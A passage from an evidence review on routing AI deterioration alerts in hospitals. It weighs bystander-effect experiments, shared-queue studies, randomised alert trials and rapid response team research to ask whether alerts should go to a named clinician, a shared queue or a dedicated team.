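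Markey (2000) is the study closest to Meta's design. Over 30 days, an assistant visited 400 internet chat rooms and asked how to look up a user's profile. When the assistant asked the whole room, help took longer to arrive in rooms with more people. When the assistant asked one person by name, this relationship almost disappeared, even though the rest of the room could still read the request. Markey didn't assign room sizes at random, so larger rooms may have been slower for other reasons.

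### Why danger weakens the effect

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, reports that an older review by Latané and Nida (1981) found that about 75% of people helped when alone and fewer than 53% when in groups.

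The effect was weaker in situations that people saw as dangerous. Fischer and colleagues favour the explanation that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt, which makes them more agitated and therefore more likely to act. Other bystanders might also provide backup when there is a physical threat.

In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, 50% of participants who were alone went to help when a slightly built man became violent towards a woman, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When the violent man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

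An AI alert may concern a dying patient without making the danger obvious. Duke's page states the risk but not the reason for it, and with most of the warning scores described earlier, the majority of alerts are false. The recipient is in much the same position as the students in the seizure experiment. Of 65 students, 26 said afterwards that they hadn't known exactly what was happening, and 20 had thought the seizure might be fake. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore be a bigger problem for a risk score than for a cardiac arrest alarm. If so, telling staff why the model raised the alert or reducing false alarms could make a shared queue work better.

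Real incidents fit this explanation less well. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review of research using cameras, cites work by Lindegaard and colleagues in which the danger of an incident was unrelated to whether bystanders intervened.

### How individuals can help less and groups help more

Recordings of street conflicts seem to contradict the bystander effect. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed surveillance footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised by about 10% the odds that someone would intervene.

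But the average conflict had 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four stepped in. Most individuals did nothing, and most victims still got help. The two rates are connected by a formula that Darley and Latané applied to their own results. If each of n people responds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that someone responds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A larger group lowers p but raises n, and the result depends on which change has the larger effect. The table applies the formula to the seizure and e-mail experiments.

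| Experiment | People who could respond | Each one responds | Someone responds (calculated) | Average number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darley and Latané, before the voice cut out | 1 | 85% | 85% | 0.9 |
| | 2 | 62% | 86% | 1.2 |
| | 5 | 31% | 84% | 1.6 |
| Blair and colleagues, within two weeks | 1 | 38% | 38% | 0.4 |
| | 2 | 33% | 55% | 0.7 |
| | 15 | 14% | 90% | 2.1 |
| | 50 | 14% | over 99% | 7 |

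In the seizure experiment, the two changes almost cancel out, and the victim's chance of getting help within two minutes is about 85% whatever the group's size. In the e-mail experiment, the sender is much more likely to get a response from the larger group. Both results are more favourable to pools than the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

A pool could answer as many alerts as a named person and still be too slow for the most urgent ones. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having been helped, while a victim with five listeners had no chance. Larger groups also duplicate more work. Fifty people have to read the library request to produce seven replies, when the sender needs one.

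The formula's main weakness is that it treats people's decisions as independent. If everyone on a ward has stopped trusting the model, a pool of five is hardly better than one person. The street recordings are limited too, because Philpot and colleagues counted a calming gesture as an intervention and didn't compare groups with lone bystanders. People in the street could also see whether anyone else was stepping in. However, Philpot and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Stalder (2008), which found that larger groups were more likely to provide help in experiments where the bystanders were apart but knew of each other. Staff sharing a remote queue are in roughly the same situation.

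### Do people work more slowly from a shared queue?

The previous section's calculations for four reviewers showed that pooling could lose its advantage if it made people slower. The main laboratory evidence for such a slowdown comes from *Humans Are Not Machines* (Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha, 2018). Each participant played one of four supermarket cashiers, with a computer playing the other three, and moved sliders to match the prices of five items in each customer's cart. Some participants had their own queue of customers, and others shared a single queue with the simulated cashiers.

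In the online version of the experiment, the median time per cart was 15% longer with a shared queue (18.0 seconds) than with separate queues (15.6 seconds). In Purdue University's *In the Queue* (2016), Rosokha attributes the difference to accountability: some people treat a shared queue as a shared task and expect others to work faster. Cashiers also worked more slowly when they couldn't see how long the queue was, though paying them for speed could cancel or reverse that effect.

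*Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes two repeats of the online experiment, neither of which replicated the slowdown. Each had about 250 participants, compared with 113 in the original. Carts took 1% longer with a shared queue in one repeat and 1% less time in the other, and neither difference was significant. The repeats covered only the version with a visible queue and flat pay, and participants earned $3 instead of the original $1.25 and were slower overall. Even so, the original laboratory result is now weak support for the idea that sharing a queue makes people slow down.

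Better evidence comes from a supermarket in Shanghai that had shared and separate checkout queues side by side. Wang and Zhou, in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, combined till records with video and found that cashiers took 10.7% longer per customer in shared queues than in separate queues of the same length. In practice the shared queues were longer, which made cashiers hurry, so the overall slowdown was 6.9%. Wang and Zhou attribute the slowdown mainly to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task that others share.

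For the four reviewers who get 16 alerts an hour, the 10.7% slowdown from Shanghai would raise the mean wait in the shared queue from 9 minutes to about 22. That is still less than half the wait with separate queues, but it would cancel about a third of the time saved by pooling.

### From strangers to staff on duty

Hospital staff are probably more reliable than students who hear a stranger choke over an intercom, because unlike the students they have training, an assigned role and the prospect of meeting the other listeners again. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when the bystanders knew each other. Group identity can even reverse the effect. In experiments by Levine and Crowther (2008) that Barleben and O’Mahony summarise, women were more likely to intervene in an attack on a woman when they were with other women, and less likely when they were with men. A close-knit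 ward team might similarly respond better than a group of agency nurses who have just met.

Training could also have the opposite effect, because people who know that a colleague is better qualified have a good reason to leave an alert to them. Darley and Latané tested this by telling some students that the other listener had worked in an emergency ward. All of these students reported the seizure before the voice cut out, so they clearly weren't waiting for the expert, but there were only five of them.

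Code reviewers are a better guide than students to how nurses will respond to alerts. They are trained and paid, they answer requests every day alongside other work, and colleagues notice if they don't. Naming one reviewer still saved time, which suggests that diffusion of responsibility persists even among people whose job is to respond. The size of the saving is harder to apply to nurses. An engineer can usually put off a code review, and the author can send a reminder. A patient whose condition is worsening may be unable to remind anyone, and a nurse who answers late is often with another patient, in which case a name on the alert would make no difference.

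Asking staff whether a shared queue affects them may not show whether it does. In the seizure experiment, the students who believed that others were listening said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did.

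## Randomised trials of automated alerts in hospitals

Nearly all randomised trials of hospital alerts compare sending an alert with not sending one, so any evidence about who should receive it has to come from comparing different trials.

The two most closely matched trials took place at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a 1,250-bed teaching hospital in St. Louis, Missouri, and sent nearly the same alert to different recipients.

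### Charge nurse, then response team

In *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients Hospitalized*, Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested alerts sent to the pager of the ward's charge nurse. Their software estimated each patient's risk of needing intensive care from 36 items in the record, giving most weight to vital signs such as breathing rate and blood pressure. They sorted eight medical wards into four pairs with similar alert rates and randomly picked one ward from each pair to receive the alerts for most of 2011. On the other four wards, the software stored the alerts and paged nobody.

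The charge nurse had to assess the patient and then tell the responsible doctor about the alert, or call the rapid response team if the patient already looked much worse. Bailey and colleagues thought charge nurses were best placed to make the first assessment, especially in the evening, when fewer doctors were on duty. But the patient could benefit only if the nurse passed the alert on and somebody then acted.

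Two years later the hospital removed one of those steps. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef et al., 2014), the alert went straight to the phone of the rapid response team's nurse, who had no other clinical duties. The nurse had to respond within 20 minutes, score the patient's condition and decide on treatment with the team's doctor or the patient's own doctors. A checklist covered the goals of care, drugs, tests and immediate support such as oxygen and fluids.

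This time the researchers randomised patients instead of wards. Over about four months, 571 of the 4,731 patients on eight medical wards triggered an alert. The software sent the alerts for 286 of these patients to the nurse and hid the alerts for the other 285.

| Patients who triggered an alert | Bailey: charge nurse paged | Bailey: no page | Kollef: response nurse alerted | Kollef: alert hidden |
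|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 1,194 | 1,159 | 286 | 285 |
| Went to intensive care | 16% | 14% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 11% | 10% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Median stay | 7.1 days | 6.9 days | 4.5 days | 5.3 days |

The alerts made no measurable difference to transfers or deaths, whichever recipient they went to. In the second trial, the two groups also differed little in discharges to nursing homes or long-term care (26.9% with the alert and 26.3% without), and in readmissions within 30 days (18.5% and 21.8%) and 180 days (43.4% and 41.1%). The only significant difference was in length of stay, which averaged 8.4 days with the alert and 9.4 days without it.

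The number of pages probably doesn't explain the first result. Based on the trial's figures, each ward received about 1.6 pages a day, and half of the alerts that preceded a transfer to intensive care came more than 25 hours before it. Nurses may still have doubted the alerts, since only 15% of alerted patients went on to intensive care. Bailey and colleagues also suggest that charge nurses may have learned nothing new from the alert. A bigger problem is that nobody checked whether the nurses phoned the doctors. If few nurses did, patients on the two sets of wards received much the same care.

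Kollef and colleagues recorded what happened in the 24 hours after an alert. The response nurse phoned the doctor about 28.7% of patients whose alert went through and 19.6% of those whose alert was hidden. That is one extra call for every 11 patients, which is unlikely to be enough to reduce deaths. Staff also started monitoring blood oxygen in more of the patients whose alert went through (7.0% against 2.1%). Patients with hidden alerts were more likely to get new antibiotics (42.5% against 32.2%), and the researchers could not explain this difference.

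### How much the pair can prove

The two trials give some reason to think that the recipient matters. Both took place in the same hospital with the same alert threshold, but stays became shorter only in the second, where alerts went to a trained nurse with time to answer them. The evidence is weak, though, because the second trial also introduced a deadline and a checklist. Its patients seem to have been different too, since even those with hidden alerts had shorter stays and fewer deaths than patients in the first trial.

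Staff on the study wards had also begun calling the response team more often, from 121 times in 2009 to 415 times in 2012. During the second trial they could still call it for a patient whose alert was hidden, and they did so for 16.5% of these patients within a day. An alert has less to add on a ward where nurses already call for help readily.

The shorter stay may be due to chance. The researchers compared seven outcomes, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about 30% of the time. Also, a significant result in one trial and a non-significant result in another are not enough to show that the trials disagree.

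The second trial was also too small to show whether alerts affected deaths. Its result is compatible with anything from roughly halving the odds of death to raising them by three-quarters. Kollef and colleagues planned for 514 patients, which they calculated was enough to detect a fall in transfers from 20% to 12%. The usual two-sided calculation gives about 650, and few alerts could be expected to reduce transfers that much.

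Intensive care transfers are a doubtful measure of whether an alert helps patients. A good alert might prevent some transfers by getting patients treated on the ward, and cause others by getting patients to intensive care before they collapse. If both happen, the total can stay the same while patients do better.

### A score the whole team can see

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that looks for signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check more often and write more notes than the rules require. The model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon, updated every hour, with no page and no single recipient.

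The icon appears beside the patient's name on the list that clinicians see when they log in. Every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on the patient's team can see it, and double-clicking it shows the reasons for the score. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone. The hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

The researchers randomised 74 hospital units, including intensive care units, at two health systems in the north-eastern United States. Half the units displayed the icon for a year. The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered 60,893 hospital stays. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon. The risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was 7.5% lower, while the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

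Rossetti and colleagues reported an 11.2% reduction in length of stay. But their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%, which is consistent with the average stays of 6.6 and 7.2 days.

The counting method is unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. The comparison counted 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without, but it included a death only if it was the first bad event in the patient's stay. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later did not count as a death. Since the icon led to more of these transfers, it could have moved some deaths out of the count without preventing them. Applying the adjusted ratios to the raw numbers gives about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers, so uncounted deaths could explain the whole benefit only if nearly all the patients in the extra transfers later died.

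The researchers excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the measured events. This may also have biased the results, though by an amount that is harder to estimate. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, some dying patients would have been left out of the icon group's figures.

### Visible to everyone, but not ownerless

If the benefit is real, an alert can save lives without naming one person or interrupting anybody, which is striking given the experiments on diffusion of responsibility. But the icon went to people who were already looking after the patient, and the patient's nurse and doctor kept their usual duties. CONCERN therefore provides little evidence about a shared queue whose members were not already caring for the patient.

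Rossetti and colleagues report that the model gives warning 42 hours earlier than other early warning systems, so a doctor who overlooks the yellow icon in the morning may still see it in the afternoon. The same icon would be a poor way to announce a problem that needs a response within ten minutes.

The information in the icon may matter more than how many people saw it. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti describes the system as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". A nurse may already know that a patient looks wrong when the doctor, who has the authority to change the treatment, does not. Paging the nurse wouldn't inform the doctor. The Barnes-Jewish charge nurses, who still had to persuade a doctor by phone, may have been in this position.

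Another trial of a shared display had a less encouraging result. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* randomised groups of patients on a heart ward to have their predicted risk displayed or not. The trial did not prescribe how staff should respond. It covered 10,422 hospital visits, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* that the display did not improve patients' outcomes. The display's model relied on continuous heart monitoring, which staff on a heart ward already watch, so it may have added less than CONCERN's display did.

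Kim and colleagues also point out that the hospitals in the CONCERN trial were largely those where its model was developed. Nurses elsewhere may document their worries differently. The objection is fair, though Kim's team includes VUNO employees, and VUNO makes a competing system.

### Do alerts need a dedicated recipient?

One explanation for the mixed record of hospital alerts is that they work when a central or dedicated recipient handles them. Deaths fell under Kaiser's programme, which fits this explanation, but the programme was not a randomised trial. Other hospitals' programmes cannot isolate the recipient's effect either. RWJBarnabas Health, for example, attributes the lower mortality in its hospitals to a combination of staff training, alerts in the record and automatic notification of response teams.

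The randomised trials do not fit well with the idea that alerts work better when they go to a dedicated recipient. Deaths fell in the CONCERN trial, which had no dedicated recipient, but not in the Barnes-Jewish trial, where the response nurse was about as dedicated as a recipient can be.

In SCREEN, a large Saudi trial described by NEJM Journal Watch, software checked about 60,000 adults on 45 wards for signs of sepsis and alerted the patient's own nurse and physician, who both had to acknowledge and document the alert. The software used a simple score with three criteria, not a machine-learning model. The wards switched the alert on at different times, in random order, between 2019 and 2021. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports significantly fewer deaths in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on.

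| Trial | Who saw the alert first | Required response | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Ward's charge nurse | Assess, then call a doctor or the response team | No fewer deaths |
| Kollef and colleagues | Response team's nurse | Respond within 20 minutes | No fewer deaths, shorter stay |
| CONCERN | Whole care team, on a shared display | None beyond existing rules | Fewer deaths, shorter stay |
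| PM-IMPACCT | Ward staff, on a shared display | None | No improvement |
| SCREEN | Patient's nurse and physician | Acknowledge and document | Fewer deaths |

The two trials that found fewer deaths with alerts both showed the warning to the patient's own doctor as well as the nurse. They were also by far the largest, with about 60,000 patients or hospital stays each, so they could detect effects that the Barnes-Jewish trials would have missed. Five trials with different models, illnesses and instructions are too few to tell whether the difference in deaths came from who received the warning or from the size of the trials.

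Sometimes the best recipient is the person who controls the next step in treatment. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 sepsis patients in an emergency department. The software flagged the patient in the record and also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Because the only comparison was with standard care, it is unknown how much of the gain came from notifying the pharmacist.

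The next large trial again tests alerts sent to a rapid response team. Kim and colleagues randomised the order in which four South Korean hospitals replaced their conventional warning scores with VUNO's DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. The response team reviews each alert but does not have to act on it. Each hospital set its DeepCARS threshold to produce about as many alerts as before, which should help to separate the effect of the alerts' quality from the burden of handling them. The trial finished recruiting in March 2026, and the main results are due in 2027. The results will not show who should receive the alert, because the response team receives it in every hospital.

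### A trial that would randomise the recipient

In 2006, a teaching hospital came close to directly comparing alerts sent to a named person with alerts sent to a shared queue. It randomly assigned each critical laboratory result to either an automatic page to the responsible physician or the usual phone call from the laboratory to the patient's ward. The median time to an order or treatment was 16 minutes with the page and 39.5 minutes with the call. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 141 minutes with the page, compared with 104.5 minutes with the call.

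This pattern is consistent with the named physician sometimes being out of reach. However, with only 165 results, the difference between the groups was not significant. The trial also replaced a human caller with an automatic page, so the recipient was not the only change.

A cleaner trial would keep the model, threshold, wording, blocking period and staff the same. Comparing a charge nurse with a response nurse would test differences in their training and workload as well as the route. If several response nurses shared each shift, the trial could compare alerts sent to a named nurse with alerts sent to a queue shared by those same nurses. Both routes would use the same device, since a pager and a silent list differ in more than who receives the alert. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) varied the delivery method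 instead, randomising sepsis alerts to pagers, the electronic record or smartphones and measuring how soon clinicians acknowledged them.

A trial comparing the two routes would also need to give both the same fallback. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* offers a model. Its software alerted the patient's designated nurse, sent a reminder after 15 minutes and alerted the senior nurse in charge after 30. If only the named route had such a fallback, any difference between the routes could be due to the fallback.

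It would be better to randomise blocks of time than single alerts, so that each hospital uses one route for two weeks and then perhaps the other. Each hospital would then serve as its own comparison. Randomising single alerts would be the most efficient design in theory, but the same nurses would handle named and shared alerts at once and might favour those with their name on them, as could also happen in Meta's code review trial. Patients who stay through a switch would be counted under the route in use at their first alert.

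The main outcome should be the share of alerts with no bedside assessment within an hour. The laboratory trial shows why a median or an average would not be enough. The researchers should also count interruptions, duplicate visits and delays to other patients, since a route might speed up responses to alerts but disrupt other work.

A rough sample size follows from a standard formula. If the shares of late alerts under the two routes are p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires:

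alerts per route = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 20% of alerts are late under one route and 15% under the other, the trial needs about 900 alerts per route, assuming alerts are independent. It needs more in practice because alerts in the same fortnight resemble each other, since the same staff are on duty and the wards are equally busy. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of alerts in each fortnight-long block and ICC (the intracluster correlation) measures the resemblance. At Duke's rate of 8.7 alerts a day, a block has about 122 alerts. If the ICC is 0.01, the value that Kim and colleagues assume for their hospitals, the multiplier is 2.2 and the trial needs about 4,000 alerts in all. Six hospitals with Duke's volume would produce that many in twelve weeks.

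Detecting a difference in deaths would require a far larger trial. If 10% of alerted patients die under one route and 9% under the other, the same formula gives about 13,500 patients per route, before any correction for clustering. About 12% of patients triggered an alert in the first trial at Barnes-Jewish, so a trial there would need some 230,000 admissions.

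## Rapid response teams compared with the patient's own clinicians

When a ward patient gets worse, the nurse can call the doctors who already look after that patient or a rapid response team from elsewhere in the hospital. Hospitals have built programmes around each option, and these programmes are the closest they have come to testing who should receive an alert. The main difference from an AI alert is that a nurse has already seen the patient and thinks something is wrong.

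### A rule for the patient's own team

In 2005, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, chose the patient's own clinicians to respond to nurses' calls. Under its programme, Triggers, nurses must call when a patient has any of a list of sudden changes. *Patient Status Changes Trigger Call to MD*, an interview with the programme's leaders, Michael Howell and Patricia Folcarelli, gives examples from the list, including a heart rate below 40 or above 130, blood oxygen below 90% despite extra oxygen, a sudden change in consciousness and "marked nursing concern".

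Medical Xpress' *Triggers study evaluates regular staff, ICU specialists* (2012) lists the responders as the patient's nurse, a junior doctor from the patient's team, the ward's senior nurse and a respiratory therapist. The doctor must come to the bedside, write a note with the nurse and phone the senior physician in charge of the patient. The hospital hired no extra clinical staff for this.

Howell, Ngo and Folcarelli (2012), in *Sustained effectiveness of a primary-team-based rapid response system*, followed 171,341 consecutive adult admissions over 59 months, before and after the programme began. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.09% of admissions to 0.02%. After adjustment for patient characteristics, season and number of intensive care beds, the odds of an unexpected death were 80% lower. The odds of death from any cause were 9% lower, which could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% interval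 0.82 to 1.02). After further adjustment for trends over time, the reductions were 65% for unexpected deaths, which was still statistically significant, and 5% for all deaths.

These two results are compatible. Before the programme, there were about 210 deaths in 10,000 admissions, 9 of them unexpected. Preventing all 9 would have reduced total deaths by about 4%, and the study was far too small to distinguish a reduction of that size from chance.

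### How a death comes to count as expected

Researchers usually call a death unexpected if the patient had no order limiting treatment, such as an instruction not to attempt resuscitation. The number of unexpected deaths can therefore fall because more patients survive or because doctors write more of these orders. Suppose a nurse's call brings a doctor to a man with advanced cancer and pneumonia. The doctor and the family agree not to resuscitate him, and he dies the next day. He might have died that day even without the call, but his death would then have counted as unexpected.

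Few such conversations would be needed to produce Boston's result. Unexpected deaths there fell by 7 per 10,000 admissions. Under the usual definition, extra do-not-resuscitate orders for one in 30 of the patients who died would have produced the same fall without saving anyone.

Some calls for help lead to these orders. The rapid response team at a hospital in Kansas City answered 376 calls in 20 months, and 73 patients received a do-not-resuscitate order after it visited. On the Canadian ward where nurses called the senior resident, doctors and patients agreed to limit treatment for 8 of 72 patients who had previously wanted full treatment.

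Data from 12 Dutch hospitals that introduced dedicated teams suggest that more orders to limit treatment are not the whole explanation. *Unexpected versus all-cause mortality as the endpoint* (Brunsveld-Reinders, Ludikhuize and colleagues, 2016) found that, after adjustment, the odds of any death fell by 20% and the odds of a death without a treatment limit fell by 45%. Before adjustment, deaths without a limit fell from 37 to 23 per 10,000 admissions. Deaths with a limit also fell, from 179 to 165, but they would have risen if doctors had only been writing more orders.

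Leaving out patients with treatment limits has the opposite problem, because it may exclude deaths that a response system should prevent. Of the 3,408 Dutch patients who died, 85% had a limit by the time of death, and doctors had often set or changed it in the last day or two. Some of these patients may have reached the point of having a limit because help came late.

### Denver's duty to come to the bedside

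Denver Health, a public teaching hospital, examined its own cases of failure to rescue before choosing a system. According to *Rapid response* (2009), an account by the hospital's doctors, poor outcomes often followed attempts to manage a patient's early decline without seeing the patient. Ward doctors knew how to treat the usual causes of decline, such as early sepsis or a blood clot in the lung. The same trainee doctors staffed the wards, the intensive care units and the cardiac arrest team, so a separate team would have drawn on the same people.

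*Clinical triggers* (Moldenhauer, Sabel and colleagues, 2009) describes a rule, in force from October 2006, that nurses had to call the primary team when a patient's condition changed abruptly, and the team had to come at once. It reports that cardiac arrests fell from 4.1 to 2.3 a month and that fewer patients had to return to intensive care.

One Denver case shows how the system could fail. At 21:32 a 59-year-old woman had a heart rate of 149 and a new need for oxygen. This met the criteria, but the nurse and the doctors treated it as an ordinary call, and no doctor came to examine her. At 11:58 the next morning her blood pressure was 60/40. This time the nurse used the new system, and the primary team reached her within two minutes. They found and treated a large clot in her lungs, and she survived.

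The doctors on duty that evening were a cross-cover team, which looks after other doctors' patients when those doctors are away. At night, "the patient's own team" may mean a doctor who has never met the patient and is responsible for several wards. An alert sent to the primary team's phone then reaches someone who knows less about the case than the patient's usual doctors and has less free time than a dedicated team.

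In *Clinical triggers program cuts cardio arrest rate*, Kendra Moldenhauer, the Denver hospital's director of patient safety, points out that Denver's approach avoids an extra handover. But she thinks a community hospital probably couldn't copy it, because Denver has surgeons, anaesthetists and intensive care doctors in-house.

The Canadian ward relied on even fewer people, with nurses calling one senior resident. *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System* reports that the median time from the first abnormal signs to treatment, an urgent test or a call to specialists fell from 3.4 hours to 5 minutes. The 5-minute figure covers only patients for whom a nurse called, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. Cardiac arrests fell from 2.2 to 1.2 per 1,000 patient-days on the ward but barely changed in the rest of the hospital. Deaths on the ward did not fall (10.1%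 before and 10.9% after). Some nurses found the resident's phone busy or unanswered.

### Trials and records of dedicated teams

The largest randomised test of dedicated teams is the Australian MERIT trial, which Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005) reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. Twelve hospitals introduced a team skilled in emergency and critical care, while eleven kept their usual teams, which responded only to cardiac arrests. After a four-month training period, the researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care for six months.

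Staff in the hospitals with the new teams called for emergency help almost three times as often as staff in the other hospitals (8.7 compared with 3.1 calls per 1,000 admissions). Yet the combined rate of the three outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 in the hospitals with the teams and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial may have failed to show a benefit because staff often didn't call. The team saw only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, and 8% of those who died unexpectedly without a cardiac arrest call. With 23 hospitals, the trial may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

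Nurses had some reason not to call for every patient who met the criteria. The Denver doctors calculated how many calls strict criteria would require, using MERIT's finding that about 0.6% of patients had one of the three outcomes. In 1,000 patients, criteria that caught 70% of these cases and wrongly flagged 14% of everyone else would require about 4 useful calls and 139 unnecessary ones, a positive predictive value of 3%. Nurses who call for only some of the flagged patients spare the team a lot of work but miss some patients who need help. An AI model sends an alert for every patient who crosses its threshold, so switching from nurses' calls to automatic alerts could greatly increase the work of whoever receives them.

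The Kansas City hospital had a team of three from intensive care. *Rapid Response Team Did Not Reduce Hospital-wide Codes or Mortality* (Pierson, 2009) summarises a study by Chan and colleagues (2008), who compared about 24,000 admissions before the team started with 25,000 afterwards. The adjusted odds of a cardiac arrest outside intensive care fell by 41%. But neither cardiac arrests across the hospital (odds ratio 0.76, 95% interval 0.57 to 1.01) nor deaths (0.95, 0.81 to 1.11) fell significantly. One possible reason is that the team moved many sick patients to intensive care, where staff were ready for an arrest and didn't need to call for help.

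On these figures, it made little difference who responded. Ward arrests fell by 41% with Kansas City's intensive care team, 44% with Denver's primary teams and about half with the Canadian resident. Total deaths fell by about 5% in both Kansas City and Boston, but neither result was statistically significant. The confidence intervals are wide, so there could still be a real difference between the two approaches. Chan and colleagues calculated that detecting a 5% fall in deaths would take 148,000 patients in each period, almost six times as many as they had.

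Comparing unexpected deaths is even less reliable, because hospitals evidently count them differently. *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016) includes a Montpellier study in which the starting rate was about 24 times Boston's.

| Study | Who came | Unexpected deaths per 1,000 admissions, without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues, Boston | Patient's own clinicians | 0.9 | 0.2 |
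| MERIT, Australia | Dedicated team | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues, Netherlands | Dedicated team | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Montpellier, France | Dedicated team led by an intensive care doctor | 21.9 | 17.4 |

### What before-and-after studies cannot rule out

Girotra, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Rapid Response Teams With Hospital Mortality in Medicare Patients*, studied 56 American hospitals from 2000 to 2014, with about 2.5 million admissions before the hospitals had rapid response teams and 2.6 million after. Adjusted mortality was already falling by 2.7% a year before the teams started. The teams brought no significant extra fall in their first year and did not speed up the trend. Mortality was lower than expected at four hospitals and higher than expected at two.

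The periods before and after the teams started were each a little over seven years long. A fall of 2.7% a year adds up to about 18% between the middle of one period and the middle of the next. A researcher who compared only the two averages would have credited the teams with that 18% fall, even if the teams had saved nobody.

MERIT shows the same danger over a shorter time. It found that cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly from the baseline months in the two groups of hospitals combined. Without the comparison hospitals, the new teams would probably have got credit for a fall that also happened in hospitals that lacked them.

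Howell and colleagues adjusted for trends over time, which makes their study stronger than a simple comparison of averages. But this adjustment can't separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of other changes made at about the same time. *Triggers happy* (2008), Howell and Folcarelli's account of the programme's first years, mentions several. The hospital changed how doctors ordered oxygen and how staff monitored patients' breathing. It also redesigned the warning signs for patients at risk of choking and stopped kitchen staff from delivering food directly to those patients. These changes grew out of the programme's reviews, so they are arguably part of its success, but another hospital would not get the same benefit just by sending alerts to the primary team.

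In Montpellier, one of four hospitals introduced a dedicated team, and unexpected deaths fell significantly there but not in the other three. A regional trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, although something else may have changed at that hospital. Beitler, Link and colleagues (2011) found in *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* that total deaths at a public teaching hospital fell from 15.50 to 13.74 per 1,000 admissions, and that the fall remained after adjustment for the earlier trend. Dedicated teams may therefore reduce deaths in some hospitals even if they don't on average.

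Most of the evidence that rapid response systems reduce cardiac arrests comes from non-randomised studies, which are a weaker design than randomised trials. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) is an evidence review written for an international committee on resuscitation. Of the 56 non-randomised studies, 39 found significantly fewer cardiac arrests after a hospital introduced a rapid response system. None of the three randomised trials, one of which was MERIT, found a significant reduction. In another trial, the odds that a patient received resuscitation appeared to fall by 27%, but the effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for time and for similarities among patients on the same ward.

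The committee still makes a weak recommendation that hospitals consider such systems. Allan and colleagues also report that systems with more calls and more senior doctors seemed to prevent more arrests, but they list the ideal make-up of the team as an open question.

Tokareva and Romano's review for the US government was more hopeful. It covered 19 American studies and four earlier reviews published from 2018 to 2023, and concluded that rapid response systems may greatly reduce deaths and cardiac arrests. But they rated the evidence as weak. None of the 19 studies was a randomised trial, and ten had a critical risk of bias. One of the earlier reviews, by the research network Cochrane, gave more weight to randomised trials and found little or no effect on deaths. Cochrane's conclusion about deaths seems safer, while a reduction in ward arrests is plausible but unproven.

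### Ownership against availability

The best argument for the primary team is that its members know what is normal for the patient and remain responsible for the patient's care afterwards. Howell objects that a separate team treats the patient and then "gives the care back" to doctors who weren't involved in the decision. He and his colleagues also argue that intensive care specialists may do more good by staying with their own patients.

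A Portuguese study cited in *Emergency critical care* found that the team spent a median of 35 minutes at the bedside per call. If the responders also have patients in intensive care, those patients are without them for that time. The US agency's reviewers found too little evidence to judge the resulting harm.

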